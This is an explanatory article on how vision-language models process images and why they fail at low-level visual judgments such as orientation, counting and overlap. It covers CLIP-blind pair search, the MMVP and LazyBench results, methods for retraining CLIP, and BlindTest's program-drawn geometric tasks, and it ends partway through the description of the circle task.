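# Low-level visual failures of vision-language models found without starting from verbal hypotheses

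## How vision-language models process images, and how their failures are searched for

A vision-language model (VLM), which some papers call a "multimodal large language model", is a neural network that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Chat assistants that accept photographs run on VLMs, as do programs that read charts and scanned documents. By 2024 the best VLMs could explain what was odd about a picture of a man ironing clothes on a moving taxi. That year, two papers reported that these models often got far easier questions wrong. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) collected pairs of photographs on which the models misjudged details such as which way a dog was facing. *Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) used drawings of plain shapes, on which the models misjudged whether two circles overlapped.

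### From pixels to an answer

A vision-language model might be given a photograph of a dog in profile and asked whether the dog faces left or right. In the most common design, a vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, and an adapter converts those lists into a form the language model can take as input. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, an open model that is a simple example of this design.

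The encoder is usually a Vision Transformer, a design that *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced. It first cuts the image into square patches. LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA's successor, takes an image of 336 by 336 pixels and uses patches 14 pixels wide, which gives a 24 by 24 grid of 576 patches. Each colour patch holds 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 raw values, and a learned linear map turns these into a vector (a list) of 1,024 numbers. The encoder then adds a learned "position embedding" to each vector to mark the patch's position. At the start of training these embeddings carry no information about the two-dimensional layout, so the network has to learn from data which patches are neighbours. Each later layer updates every patch's vector using the vectors of all the other patches, so the vector for a dog's nose can come to depend on where the tail is.

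The image encoder outputs 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each. The adapter maps each vector to 5,120 numbers, the size LLaVA-1.5's language model uses for a word, according to the figures in *X-LLaVA* (2024). In the first LLaVA, the adapter was a single matrix. The language model then handles the image vectors ("visual tokens") much as it handles the words of the question, and writes its answer one word-piece at a time.

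The encoder processes the image before the question plays any part, an arrangement known as late fusion. It produces the same vectors whether the user asks about the dog's breed or its direction, and Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues suspected that this caused the errors they found. If a detail is missing from the vectors, the language model can only guess. LLaVA's training did not change which details the encoder captured, because Liu and colleagues kept the encoder frozen throughout. They first trained the adapter on 595,000 captioned images, then trained the adapter and language model together on 158,000 sample exchanges. A text-only version of GPT-4 had written those exchanges using only captions and the coordinates of labelled boxes.

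The other feature is compression. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how Gemma 3, an open Google model, computes 4,096 patch vectors from an image of 896 by 896 pixels and averages them down to 256 visual tokens. Each token then covers an area 56 pixels wide, so a gap of a few pixels between two circles can easily fall inside one. Qwen3-VL merges its patch vectors in groups of four. It also sends vectors from three levels of the encoder directly into the first three layers of the language model, which the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) says preserves low-level as well as high-level information.

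Not every current model has this three-part structure. Most still start from a pretrained encoder, but Kimi K3's developers train the encoder from scratch along with the language model, and some recent models have no encoder at all. One of these, Gemma 4 12B Unified, groups raw pixels into blocks 48 pixels wide and feeds them almost directly to the language model (*How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, 2026). In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) compared the three approaches by training every model from scratch on the same data with the same total compute. An encoder trained jointly with the language model did as well as a pretrained one. Models without an encoder did worse on questions about images, most of all on reading text and charts, even when the language model received as many extra parameters as the encoder would have had. A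 weakness that researchers traced to a particular pretrained encoder in 2024 may therefore not carry over to a model built in 2026, and needs to be tested again.

### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An embedding is the list of numbers by which an encoder represents an image or a sentence. For a whole image, a Vision Transformer typically takes it from one extra vector that travels through the network alongside the patches. To compare two embeddings, researchers usually compute their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

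$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}$$

Suppose an encoder used only two numbers, and gave a left-facing dog the embedding (3, 4) and a right-facing dog (4, 3). Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Both vectors have length 5, so their cosine similarity is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, which means they point in almost the same direction. If a second encoder gave the same photographs the embeddings (3, 4) and (4, −3), the sum would be 12 − 12 = 0, which means the vectors are at a right angle. Length doesn't affect cosine similarity, so (6, 8) has a similarity of exactly 1 with (3, 4). Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but the calculation is the same.

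The first of these encoders gives the two dogs nearly identical embeddings, while the second gives them embeddings that are far apart. If CLIP behaves like the first and DINOv2 like the second on two visibly different images, those images form a CLIP-blind pair. Such comparisons use the embedding of the whole image, but LLaVA passes the grid of patch vectors to its language model, and those vectors may hold details that the whole-image embedding lacks.

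### What captions teach an encoder

CLIP is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) presented in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They trained it at OpenAI on 400 million images from the internet and their accompanying text. Each training step takes a batch of 32,768 image–text pairs, raises the cosine similarity between each image and its own text, and lowers it for the more than one billion mismatched pairs in the batch. In an earlier attempt, they trained a network to predict the exact words of each caption, but it learned much more slowly. The final method only requires the encoders to match each image with its text as a whole.

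Training therefore favors an image encoder that records whatever helps distinguish one caption from another. For the caption "our terrier at the beach", the breed, the sand and the sea all help. The direction the dog's nose points helps only if captions mention it or if it correlates with something they mention.

Captions leave out much of what an image shows. *A Survey of Current Datasets for Vision and Language Research* (2015) found that captions in one densely labelled collection named on average 2.7 of the roughly 8 main objects in an image. Captions mention relations between objects even less often. Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, searched LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned web images, and found common spatial prepositions such as "under" or "left of" in about 0.2% of captions. Writers may skip a relation because it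 is obvious (a house is normally above the water) or because it does not matter to them. "Left" is also ambiguous, since it can mean the viewer's left or that of the person in the picture.

In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) checked sample captions by hand to see whether words for spatial relations and counts described something visible. They estimated that 0.1% of LAION captions describe spatial relations and 1.7% give counts, while the word "black" appears in 3.2%. Given the same 100 photographs, annotators with a standard captioning brief wrote 23 captions that contained a count, and annotators whose brief asked for counts wrote 43.

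The pattern of CLIP's errors fits this account. In the 2023 study, four CLIP variants always picked the right caption when the options differed only in colour. When the options differed only in a preposition, they averaged 31%, where guessing would give 25%. The link between captions and a whole VLM's behaviour is weaker. When Kamath and colleagues raised the share of counting examples in LLaVA-1.5's extra training data to 39%, its counting accuracy rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. The same amount of ordinary data raised it to 50.7%, so the counting examples had a real but small effect. Some models with undisclosed or mixed training data, including Gemini 1.5 Flash and Qwen2-VL 7B, already scored about 98% on the spatial test. Sparse captions probably explain much of what CLIP leaves out, but later training can evidently make up for some of it. Qwen3-VL's developers, for example, used a model to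 rewrite web captions so that they describe spatial layout.

### An encoder trained without captions

Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, a group based largely at Meta, trained DINOv2 on 142 million images with no text (*DINOv2*, 2023). Training uses two copies of the network, a student and a teacher. In one task, they receive different crops of the same image, and the student learns to match the teacher's output. In the other, some patches are hidden from the student but not from the teacher, and the student learns to match the teacher's output for those patches. The teacher is a running average of earlier versions of the student, so training uses no human labels.

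DINOv2's developers left text out of its training because captions "only approximate the rich information in images", so an encoder that learns from them may miss pixel-level detail. Training DINOv2 to fill in blank patches rewards it for keeping track of local detail, including detail that a caption would leave out. But it is also trained to match crops of the same image, which rewards it for ignoring whatever changes between crops. It is therefore not a neutral measure of how different two images look, and it presumably misses some details too.

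VLM builders have mostly not switched to image-only training, even though it may keep more detail. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) gives a practical reason. DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, learned slowly once it was attached to a language model, so the developers chose an encoder already aligned with language. This result may depend on the training setup. In the experiments of Brown and colleagues, where the encoder kept learning inside the VLM, image-only pretraining gave results comparable to CLIP-style pretraining.

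### Which failures count as low-level

A low-level visual property is one that a person can judge with little knowledge of the world, such as orientation, overlap, crossing, contour or count. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues modelled their tests on optometrists' charts and used only lines, circles and other flat shapes, because they wanted to measure seeing separately from reasoning.

The line between seeing and reasoning is not sharp. One task from Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues shows a simplified subway map and asks how many single-coloured paths join two stations. Answering it means following each line through its crossings and keeping a tally, which is arguably reasoning about what one sees. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues also treat counting as a matter of sight, whereas Kamath and colleagues list counting and spatial relations among the "reasoning" skills that VLMs lack, so the two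 groups could classify the same wrong answer differently. Some questions in *Eyes Wide Shut?* concern whether the ground is wet, which requires knowing what wet ground looks like. A wrong answer about left and right may come from confusion over whose left the question means rather than from a visual error.

### Where words enter an audit

People who audit a VLM usually look for systematic failures, which are patterns of error that recur across many inputs. The familiar way to find them is language-first search, in which the auditor describes a possible weakness in words and then finds or generates images to test for it. For example, an auditor who suspects that a VLM misreads traffic lights in fog might type "traffic light in fog" into an image search, ask the model what colour each light is, and count the errors. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues,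 2022) presents AdaVision, a tool that works broadly like this and uses a language model to suggest further topics.

Words can enter such an audit at five points:

1. Choosing the suspected weakness. Someone has to think of fog, and have a word for it.
2. Obtaining images. The phrase goes to a search engine or an image generator, which returns whatever it associates with those words.
3. Writing the question. "What colour is the light?" and "Is the light red?" may produce different error rates.
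4. Judging the answer. A person or a program decides whether "amber" counts as "yellow".
5. Naming the pattern. The auditor looks over the failures and writes "fog", although "low contrast" might fit them better.

The methods that exposed many of the low-level failures are meant to avoid words at first, but they rely on words later. *Eyes Wide Shut?* used numerical disagreement between CLIP and DINOv2 to pick out pairs of suspect photographs before anyone had said what was wrong with them. People then looked at the pairs and wrote a question about each difference they noticed, and GPT-4 sorted the failures into nine named patterns based on the text of those questions. BlindTest, the set of drawn shapes from Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues, also uses written questions, with two phrasings for each image.

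BlindTest is the less pure example of a search without verbal hypotheses, because its designers began by hypothesizing that VLMs would struggle when shapes touch, overlap or sit close together. But they didn't have to describe each image in words, because a program placed the shapes by their coordinates. The gap between two circles could be a twentieth of their diameter in one image and a tenth in the next, a difference that ordinary language has no handy phrase for.

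## Image pairs that one encoder confuses and another tells apart

If two images look plainly different but CLIP gives them almost the same embedding, CLIP has probably lost the information that distinguishes them. Comparing images in pairs lets a researcher find these failures without knowing what a good embedding of each image looks like, which nobody knows. *Eyes Wide Shut?* used this idea to search for such pairs in January 2024, adapting it from MultiMon, an earlier system that looks for sentences a text encoder confuses.

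### How the search works

The researchers took their images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and LAION-Aesthetics, a set of web images that a model had rated as attractive. They embedded every image with both CLIP and DINOv2, using the ViT-L-14 size of each. A pair of images passed if its cosine similarity was above 0.95 under CLIP and below 0.6 under DINOv2. DINOv2 stands in for a human viewer at this stage, so people only need to look at the pairs that pass.

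The left-facing and right-facing dogs from the earlier two-number example, with similarities of 0.96 under CLIP and 0 under DINOv2, would pass both tests. Two photographs of a dog, one with its mouth open and one with it shut, might also have a CLIP similarity of 0.96, but DINOv2 embeddings of (3, 4) and (0, 5). Their DINOv2 similarity would then be (3 × 0 + 4 × 5) / (5 × 5) = 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees. The program would reject this pair, even though a person would see the difference at once and a VLM might well get it wrong.

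People then looked through the pairs that passed, picked out a detail in each that CLIP seemed to have missed, and wrote a question about it with two possible answers, such as "Is the dog facing left or right?" The same question is asked about both images, and the right answer differs between them. The resulting benchmark, Multimodal Visual Patterns (MMVP), has 150 pairs, which makes 300 questions when each is counted once per image.

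MMVP can show that certain failures exist, but its pairs are so heavily selected that readers cannot infer from a score how often a model misreads an ordinary photograph. *Eyes Wide Shut?* does not report how many pairs the program compared, how many passed or how many the researchers discarded. The part of ImageNet they used has about 1.28 million training images, which makes roughly 820 billion possible pairs. If only one pair in a billion passed, that would still leave 820, more than enough for a benchmark of this size.

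The search also can't find failures that CLIP and DINOv2 share. If neither encoder represents a small object at the edge of the frame, two images that differ only in that object will have high similarity under both, and the search won't select the pair for human review. DINOv2's training on crops makes such shared failures plausible.

The person who writes the question for a pair also has to guess which difference CLIP lost. Two photographs that DINOv2 places more than 53 degrees apart usually differ in many ways at once, such as the background, the light and the pose of the animal, and the similarity scores do not show which of these differences CLIP lost. The writer also needs a difference that can be put into words and has a clear answer, so a slight change in the curve of a branch would never become a question, even though it would meet the program's criteria.

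### What a pair score measures

The researchers asked each question separately so that the model could not compare the two images. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both questions correctly. Random guessing gives a 50% chance on each question and so a 25% chance on each pair.

If a model answers "left" for both dogs, it gets one question right but earns nothing for the pair. If it did this on every pair, it would answer half the questions correctly and score zero. A score well below 25% therefore suggests that a model tends to give both images the same answer, as one would expect if its encoder represented them almost identically. But a model that always chose the first option would produce the same result. The researchers checked for this with GPT-4V, OpenAI's leading image-reading model of 2023. It scored 38.7% originally, 40.3% when they swapped the order of the options,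 and 37.3% when they labelled the options with numbers instead of letters. They did not run the check on the weaker models, where this bias is a greater concern.

Later papers that report both kinds of score make it possible to see how the errors fall. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *ESC*, tested the 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, and *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary* (2026) includes results for GPT-5. Given the share of questions and the share of pairs that a model got right, simple subtraction yields the number of pairs on which it got exactly one answer right:

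| Model or strategy | Questions right | Pairs right | Both answers right | One right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer to both images | 50% | 0% | 0 | 150 | 0 |
| Random guessing (expected) | 50% | 25% | 37.5 | 75 | 37.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 54.7% | 18.7% | 28 | 108 | 14 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 69.0% | 41.3% | 62 | 83 | 5 |
| GPT-5 | 87.7% | 77.3% | 116 | 31 | 3 |

On most pairs, LLaVA-1.5 gave both images the same answer, so it was mostly not guessing at random. It got exactly one answer right on 108 of the 150 pairs, where random guessing would give about 75. Even GPT-5's remaining errors nearly all come from giving both images the same answer.

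*Eyes Wide Shut?* compares the models' pair scores with a human score of 95.7%, but the human score is the average share of individual questions that four volunteers answered correctly. An error rate of 4.3% per question means that between 4.3% and 8.6% of pairs contain an error, depending on how often the volunteers missed both questions in a pair. Human pair accuracy was therefore between 91.4% and 95.7%, or about 92% if the errors were independent. This correction is small next to the gap between humans and GPT-4V, which stays above 50 points, but it matters more for today's models.

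### Scores in 2023 and since

The researchers tested the models between September and December 2023. GPT-4V scored 38.7%, well above the 25% expected by chance, and Google's Gemini Pro was the only other model to score above chance. The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 scored 24.7%. Bard (Google's chatbot at the time) and the open models InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 also scored below chance. The original LLaVA scored 6.0% at the same image resolution as LLaVA-1.5.

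These models are now obsolete. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 77.3%, twice GPT-4V's score but still 14 to 18 points below the volunteers. Newer models may have closed more of the gap. Some of the improvement could come from memorisation, because the questions have been public since early 2024 and the images for even longer.

Small open models have improved less. *Latent Visual Contrastive Reasoning with Multi-Branch Exploration* (2026) reports MMVP scores between 46.7% and 72.3% for models with about 7 billion parameters. These are almost certainly percentages of questions answered correctly, not of pairs, because one of the scores, 54.3%, matches 163 out of 300 questions but no whole number of pairs out of 150. If so, chance is 50%, the weakest model scored slightly below chance, and the best model's 72.3% is comparable to GPT-5's 87.7%. Mistaking the 72.3% for a pair score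 would make that model seem nearly as good as GPT-5.

### The nine patterns

GPT-4 sorted MMVP's questions into nine patterns in response to a prompt asking for general patterns that an image embedding model struggles with. It was not given the images or told which questions any VLM had got wrong. The nine patterns therefore summarise what people chose to ask about, and a different summariser might have divided the questions differently.

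To test CLIP-type encoders on these patterns without a language model attached, the researchers made a second benchmark, MMVP-VLM. They turned some of the questions into short descriptions, such as one of a dog facing left and one of a dog facing right, and added a few new pairs so that each pattern had 15. An encoder gets a pair right only if it matches both images with the right descriptions. They tested ten encoders, from OpenAI's original CLIP to one with about 5 billion parameters. The table gives the number of pairs right out of 15, and the last column gives the highest score any encoder got on each pattern.

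| Pattern | What the questions ask about | OpenAI CLIP ViT-L-14 (224 pixels) | Best of ten encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation and direction | Which way a dog or a school bus faces | 2 | 4 |
| Presence of specific features | Whether some element is in the picture | 2 | 4 |
| State and condition | Whether a flag is blowing or the ground is wet | 3 | 11 |
| Quantity and count | How many objects there are | 3 | 6 |
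| Positional and relational context | Where things are in relation to each other | 2 | 5 |
| Colour and appearance | What colour something is | 8 | 10 |
| Structural and physical characteristics | Physical attributes of an object | 3 | 7 |
| Text | Words or symbols in the picture | 1 | 4 |
| Viewpoint and perspective | Where the photographer stood | 2 | 8 |

OpenAI's CLIP matched 26 of the 135 pairs (19.3%). The best single encoder was DFN ViT-H-14, a larger model that other researchers had trained on more carefully filtered data, with 53 pairs (39.3%). *Eyes Wide Shut?* concludes that bigger networks and more data help with only two patterns, colour and state, and that scaling alone will not fix the other seven. That conclusion looks sound for orientation, where no encoder matched more than 4 of 15 pairs, but it is harder to defend for viewpoint, where the score rose from 2 to 8.

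Fifteen pairs per pattern are too few to support much of this detail. One pair moves a pattern's score by 6.7 points, and an encoder that gets 3 of 15 right could have a true accuracy from about 7% to 45% (a standard 95% interval). OpenAI's CLIP got 8 colour pairs right at a resolution of 224 pixels but only 3 at 336 pixels, and sharper images seem unlikely to make colours harder to see. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) warns against interpreting individual patterns for this reason. The comparison between encoders is also biased. The search picked pairs because OpenAI's ViT-L-14 confuses them, so that encoder's low score is partly a result of the selection, and so may be some of the other encoders' advantage.

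A better measure of which patterns cause trouble comes from Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Hallucinations of Multi-modal Large Language Models*. They ran the same kind of search at about the same time, on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Their thresholds were at least 0.9 for CLIP and at most 0.55 for DINOv2, so they were more lenient about CLIP and stricter about DINOv2. From the pairs that passed, they took the 200 with the highest CLIP similarity and wrote 800 questions about the images, 100 for each of eight kinds of visual property. GPT-4V got 74.5% right. Its errors were very uneven:

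- orientation: 72 wrong out of 100
- reading text: 40
- counting: 40
- position: 30
- existence of an object: 12
- colour: 8
- relative size: 2
- shape: 0

Orientation is the weak point here too, this time based on 100 questions. Overall, GPT-4V answered three in four questions correctly, even though a search had selected the images because CLIP confuses them. A VLM may therefore misread one property of an image from a CLIP-blind pair and still read the others correctly.

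Huang and colleagues considered 204 failures too few for a benchmark, so they used them as input to a tool called VHTest. GPT-4V looked at examples of each kind of error and described in words what sort of image might cause more of them. DALL-E 3, an image generator, then made images from the descriptions, and people wrote and checked the questions. This took about 300 hours of human work and produced 1,200 images, 150 for each kind of error. GPT-4V answered only 38.3% of the open-ended questions correctly, including 15.3% of those on orientation and 21.3% of those on counting.

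The second stage starts from descriptions in words, and it found errors that the first stage, which relied on disagreement between encoders, had missed. GPT-4V had made no mistakes about shape on the COCO photographs, so Huang and colleagues made up some wrong answers and had it reason from those. On the resulting images, its accuracy on shape was 48.7%. These generated images differ from photographs in many ways, so the drop does not show that shape was the cause.

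### How far the encoder is to blame

*Eyes Wide Shut?* argues that VLMs fail on these pairs because they inherit CLIP's blind spots. As its first evidence, the paper compares CLIP's accuracy with each VLM's accuracy across the nine patterns. The correlation was 0.87 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.71 for InstructBLIP, both of which use a CLIP encoder. But each correlation is based on only nine points, so the usual 95% intervals are wide, from about 0.5 to 0.97 for LLaVA-1.5 and from about 0.1 to 0.9 for InstructBLIP.

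Google had not said which encoder Bard or Gemini used, yet their correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, as high as InstructBLIP's. GPT-4V's was 0.31. The researchers took the high correlations as a sign that closed models share CLIP's limitations. But some patterns may be harder for any model, in which case CLIP and a VLM would do poorly on the same patterns even if the VLM had never used CLIP.

The second piece of evidence is an experiment, which is more convincing because it changes the encoder and watches the score. The researchers added DINOv2's features to LLaVA, an approach they call Mixture-of-Features. In the simpler version, "additive" mixing, the language model receives a weighted average of the two encoders' patch vectors:

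$$\text{features} = \alpha \cdot \text{CLIP} + (1-\alpha) \cdot \text{DINOv2}$$

With CLIP alone, LLaVA scored 5.5% on MMVP. The score rose to 18.7% with a mix that was 75% DINOv2, then fell to 13.4% with DINOv2 alone. Across the same three setups, LLaVA's score on a test of instruction following dropped from 81.8 to 75.8 and then 68.5. In the "interleaved" version, each encoder has its own adapter, and the language model receives alternating visual tokens from the two encoders, kept in their original spatial order. This raised the MMVP score to 16.7% with no loss on the instruction test, but doubled the number of visual tokens. Increasing the token count alone, from 256 to 576 by raising LLaVA's resolution, improved the MMVP score only from 5.5% to 6.0%.

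The gain was smaller on a better model, LLaVA-1.5. Interleaving at full resolution raised its score from 24.7% to 31.3%, or ten more pairs out of 150, but lowered its score on a test of reading text in images by 2.6 points. At the lower resolution, replacing DINOv2 with MAE, an encoder that learns by filling in hidden parts of images, changed the result by only one pair (27.3% against 28.0%). This is mildly reassuring, since the search had chosen pairs that DINOv2 separates, and a benefit that only DINOv2 could provide would have been suspect.

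These experiments show that the encoder matters, but the same tables contain evidence that other parts of the model matter at least as much. LLaVA with DINOv2 alone scored 13.4%, below chance, on pairs that the researchers had selected because DINOv2 embeds them differently. An encoder that tells two images apart therefore helps only if the language model can use the difference. With the same type of CLIP encoder at the same resolution, LLaVA scored 6.0% and LLaVA-1.5 scored 24.7%. LLaVA-1.5 has a better language model and much more varied training data, and those changes added 18.7 points, more than any mixture of encoders did.

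Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Difficult Task Yes but Simple Task No*, found a more direct sign that the encoder often preserves the relevant detail. They collected pairs of images from ImageNet and MMVP with a CLIP similarity between 0.96 and 0.99. The upper limit excluded pairs so alike that people would struggle to find a difference. They judged for themselves whether two images looked different, instead of using DINOv2, which in principle allows the method to include failures that CLIP and DINOv2 share. They then wrote yes/no questions about the differences and selected images for which GPT-4V tended to answer incorrectly. The resulting benchmark, LazyBench, has 101 images, each with a yes/no question, a multiple-choice question, a short-answer question and a request for a description, all about the same detail.

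GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, answered 60.4% of the yes/no questions correctly but described the detail correctly for 84.2% of the images. Zhao and colleagues use the term "laziness" for a model describing an image correctly but answering a question about it wrong. The result for LLaVA-1.5 13B is more relevant to CLIP, because its encoder is known. It got 66 yes/no questions wrong but described the image correctly in 35 of those cases. When Zhao and colleagues had it write the description before answering, its yes/no accuracy rose from 34.7% to 50.5%.

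The yes/no figures probably overstate the effect, because the correct answer to every question is "no". A model that tends to agree with the user will do badly however well it perceives the images, and the smaller LLaVA-1.5 said "yes" to nearly everything. The multiple-choice questions avoid this problem, and the gap was smaller on them. GPT-4o scored 78.2%, six points below its score on descriptions, while LLaVA-1.5 13B did slightly better on multiple choice (52.5%) than on descriptions (48.5%). Even so, a correct description is hard to explain if the encoder had discarded the detail, and researchers who probed VLMs more closely have found that the models can correctly answer questions about images with nearly identical CLIP embeddings.

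The *ESC* experiment also improved MMVP scores without changing the encoder. Nguyen and colleagues had a second VLM check each answer. When the second model disagreed, the first received an emotionally worded message urging it to be more careful and answered again. The second model then chose between the two answers. LLaVA-1.5 7B went from 28 correct pairs to 39. Some of this gain may come from the second model, which also looks at the image, but it is as large as the gain LLaVA-1.5 13B got from a second encoder.

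### Retraining CLIP

If CLIP does lose visual detail, one remedy is to repair CLIP itself, which would benefit every system that uses it. The most direct approach is to train CLIP so that its similarity scores between images are closer to DINOv2's. *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025) did this with three versions of CLIP and raised their MMVP-VLM scores by 2.2 to 3.0 points, or three to four more pairs out of 135. This gain is surprisingly small, since the benchmark consists largely of pairs for which the two models' similarity scores differ.

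Other groups have used image generators. *un²CLIP* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) starts from unCLIP, an existing kind of generator that produces images to match a CLIP embedding. These images vary in the details that the embedding leaves out. If the embedding encodes that there is a dog but not which way it faces, the generator will produce some dogs facing left and others facing right. The embedding would have to contain the missing details for the generator to rebuild the original image.

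The mathematical version of this uses mutual information, a measure of how much one learns about an image $x$ from its embedding $E(x)$:

$$I(x; E(x)) = H(x) - H(x \mid E(x))$$

Here $H(x)$ is the uncertainty about which image it is before seeing the embedding, and $H(x \mid E(x))$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The encoder has no influence on the first term, so to make the embedding more informative one has to shrink the second. That is the same as making the original image as probable as possible given its embedding, and the generator provides an estimate of this probability. In practice, the training program adds random noise $\epsilon$ to an image and has the generator predict the noise from the noisy image $x_t$, the noise level $t$ and the embedding. It then adjusts the encoder to reduce the average squared error:

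$$\min_E \; \mathbb{E}\left[\, \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_G(x_t, t, E(x)) \rVert^2 \,\right]$$

Li and colleagues train only the encoder. They keep the generator frozen because it only works with embeddings like those CLIP originally produced. Reconstructions would get worse if the encoder drifted away from these, so training keeps the new embeddings close to the old ones, and CLIP's text encoder can still match them with captions. DIVA, an earlier method, used a generator built to work from text, so it needed an extra trainable layer to translate CLIP's embeddings. Li and colleagues suspect that this layer learns some of what the encoder should. Their training takes little compute for the field, with one pass through about 3 million images in 15 to 32 hours on eight GPUs.

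un²CLIP beat the original encoders and DIVA on MMVP-VLM, and came out slightly ahead of GenHancer, a method from about the same time that trains its own deliberately imperfect generators. *Guiding Diffusion-based Reconstruction with Contrastive Signals for Balanced Visual Representation* (2026) has since reported a higher score than either, with a gain of 14.1 points over OpenAI's CLIP at 224 pixels. That is 19 more pairs, a substantial improvement over the original 26, but it still leaves CLIP wrong on about two thirds of the benchmark.

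A third approach gives CLIP better text to learn from. *VITRIX-CLIPIN* (2025) trains it on long captions and on pairs of images that differ by a single edit, along with the edit instruction, and also reports a large improvement. All these methods are tested on the same 135 pairs, so a lead of one or two pairs means very little. Even the baseline score differs between papers, with *VITRIX-CLIPIN* listing OpenAI's CLIP at 18.5%, one pair below the figure in *Eyes Wide Shut?*.

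Higher encoder scores have only partly carried over to whole VLMs. *Guiding Diffusion-based Reconstruction with Contrastive Signals for Balanced Visual Representation* reports that a VLM with un²CLIP's encoder answered 31.3% of MMVP's pairs correctly. LLaVA-1.5 had reached the same score in 2024 with DINOv2 added alongside an unmodified CLIP, and Qwen2-VL 7B scored 41.3% with neither un²CLIP's encoder nor DINOv2.

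## Geometric tests drawn by a program

A researcher who draws images with a program can change one detail at a time, which the photographs in CLIP-blind pairs do not allow. For example, the program can draw two circles with a narrow gap between them, then redraw them with the gap closed. The right answer follows from the coordinates, so nobody has to label the pictures. BlindTest, which Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues first released in July 2024, consists of seven tasks built this way.

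### From maps and eye charts to plain shapes

By mid-2024, the best models answered more than 90% of questions correctly on standard tests of reading charts and scanned documents, but they still made mistakes on real maps and diagrams. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues showed GPT-4o a street map of New York and asked whether Catherine Street crosses Market Street. It answered yes and described where, although the two streets do not meet on the map. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly named a note in a piece of sheet music as F, but it placed the note first on the top line of the staff and then on the third line. The note was not on a line.

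Errors like these are hard to diagnose, because reading a map or a score takes knowledge as well as sight. BlindTest is modelled on eye charts but could not use existing ones, because GPT-4o already read them very well and they are so widely available online that a model may have memorised them. Eye charts also tend to show single, separate symbols, so BlindTest uses shapes that touch, overlap, sit inside one another or share edges.

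The designers' starting hypothesis, that models would struggle with exact positions and sizes, was too general to predict which tasks the models would fail. The paper says the designers expected models to succeed at two of the seven tasks (counting line crossings and counting the rows and columns of a grid) because models did well on charts and tables.

### The seven tasks

In the first task, the program draws a blue line and a red line, each with one bend. It picks each line's height at the left edge, the middle and the right edge from 12 possible rows. If the blue line's heights are 2, 9 and 3 and the red line's are 5, 4 and 6, the lines cross twice, because blue starts below red, is above it in the middle and ends below it. The program keeps drawing until it has 100 images for each answer (0, 1 or 2 crossings) at every combination of three image sizes and two line widths, or 1,800 in total.

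The table shows all the tasks, with the average accuracy of the four main models: GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Task | Images | Possible answers | Chance | Average of four models | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the crossings of two lines | 1,800 | 0 to 2 | 33.3% | 56.8% | 75.4% |
| Say whether two circles overlap or touch | 768 | yes or no | 50.0% | 86.7% | 93.6% |
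| Name the letter inside a red oval | 312 | any letter in the string | 5.8% | 79.4% | 87.9% |
| Count interlaced circles | 240 | 5 to 9 | 20.0% | 39.4% | 66.5% |
| Count interlaced pentagons | 240 | 5 to 9 | 20.0% | 31.0% | 77.7% |
| Count nested squares | 120 | 2 to 5 | 25.0% | 75.0% | 92.1% |
| Count the rows and columns of a grid | 264 | 22 grid sizes | 4.5% | 47.4% | 74.3% |
| Count the single-coloured paths between two stations | 180 | 1 to 3 | 33.3% | 48.9% | 58.2% |
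| Average | | | 24.0% | 58.1% | 77.8% |

The table has eight rows of results for seven tasks because the task of counting interlaced shapes has two versions, one with circles and one with pentagons. The average counts each version separately, so this task has twice the weight of any other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best average by a wide margin. Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 58.5%, GPT-4o 50.2% and Claude 3 Sonnet 45.7%.

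For the letter task, the program writes "Acknowledgement", "Subdermatoglyphic" or a jumble of 20 letters and draws a red oval around one letter at a time. The paper's main text gives 1,248 images for this task, but its appendix gives 312. The smaller number is probably right, because the error analysis has 12 answers per letter from each model, which fits six images per letter, each with two wordings of the question.

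The interlaced circles and pentagons form two rows, like the Olympic rings. Each nested square has sides 75% as long as those of the square around it. The grids have three to ten rows and columns, and a model has to count both correctly. Half of the grids are empty, and half have a word in every cell. In the path task, the program draws one to three coloured paths from each of four stations, moving step by step across an invisible 18 by 18 grid. It then picks two connected stations for the question.

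In most of the errors on letters, models named a letter next to the circled one, so they had found roughly the right place. In some errors, models mixed the oval into the letter. Gemini 1.5 Pro sometimes read a circled "a" as "@", and GPT-4o often answered "o" whatever letter was inside.

### One pair of circles, pixel by pixel

The smallest canvas for the circle task is 384 pixels wide, and the largest circles on it have a diameter of a quarter of that, or 96 pixels. The program sets the gap between the circles as a multiple $d$ of their diameter $\phi$:

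$$\text{gap} = d \times \phi$$

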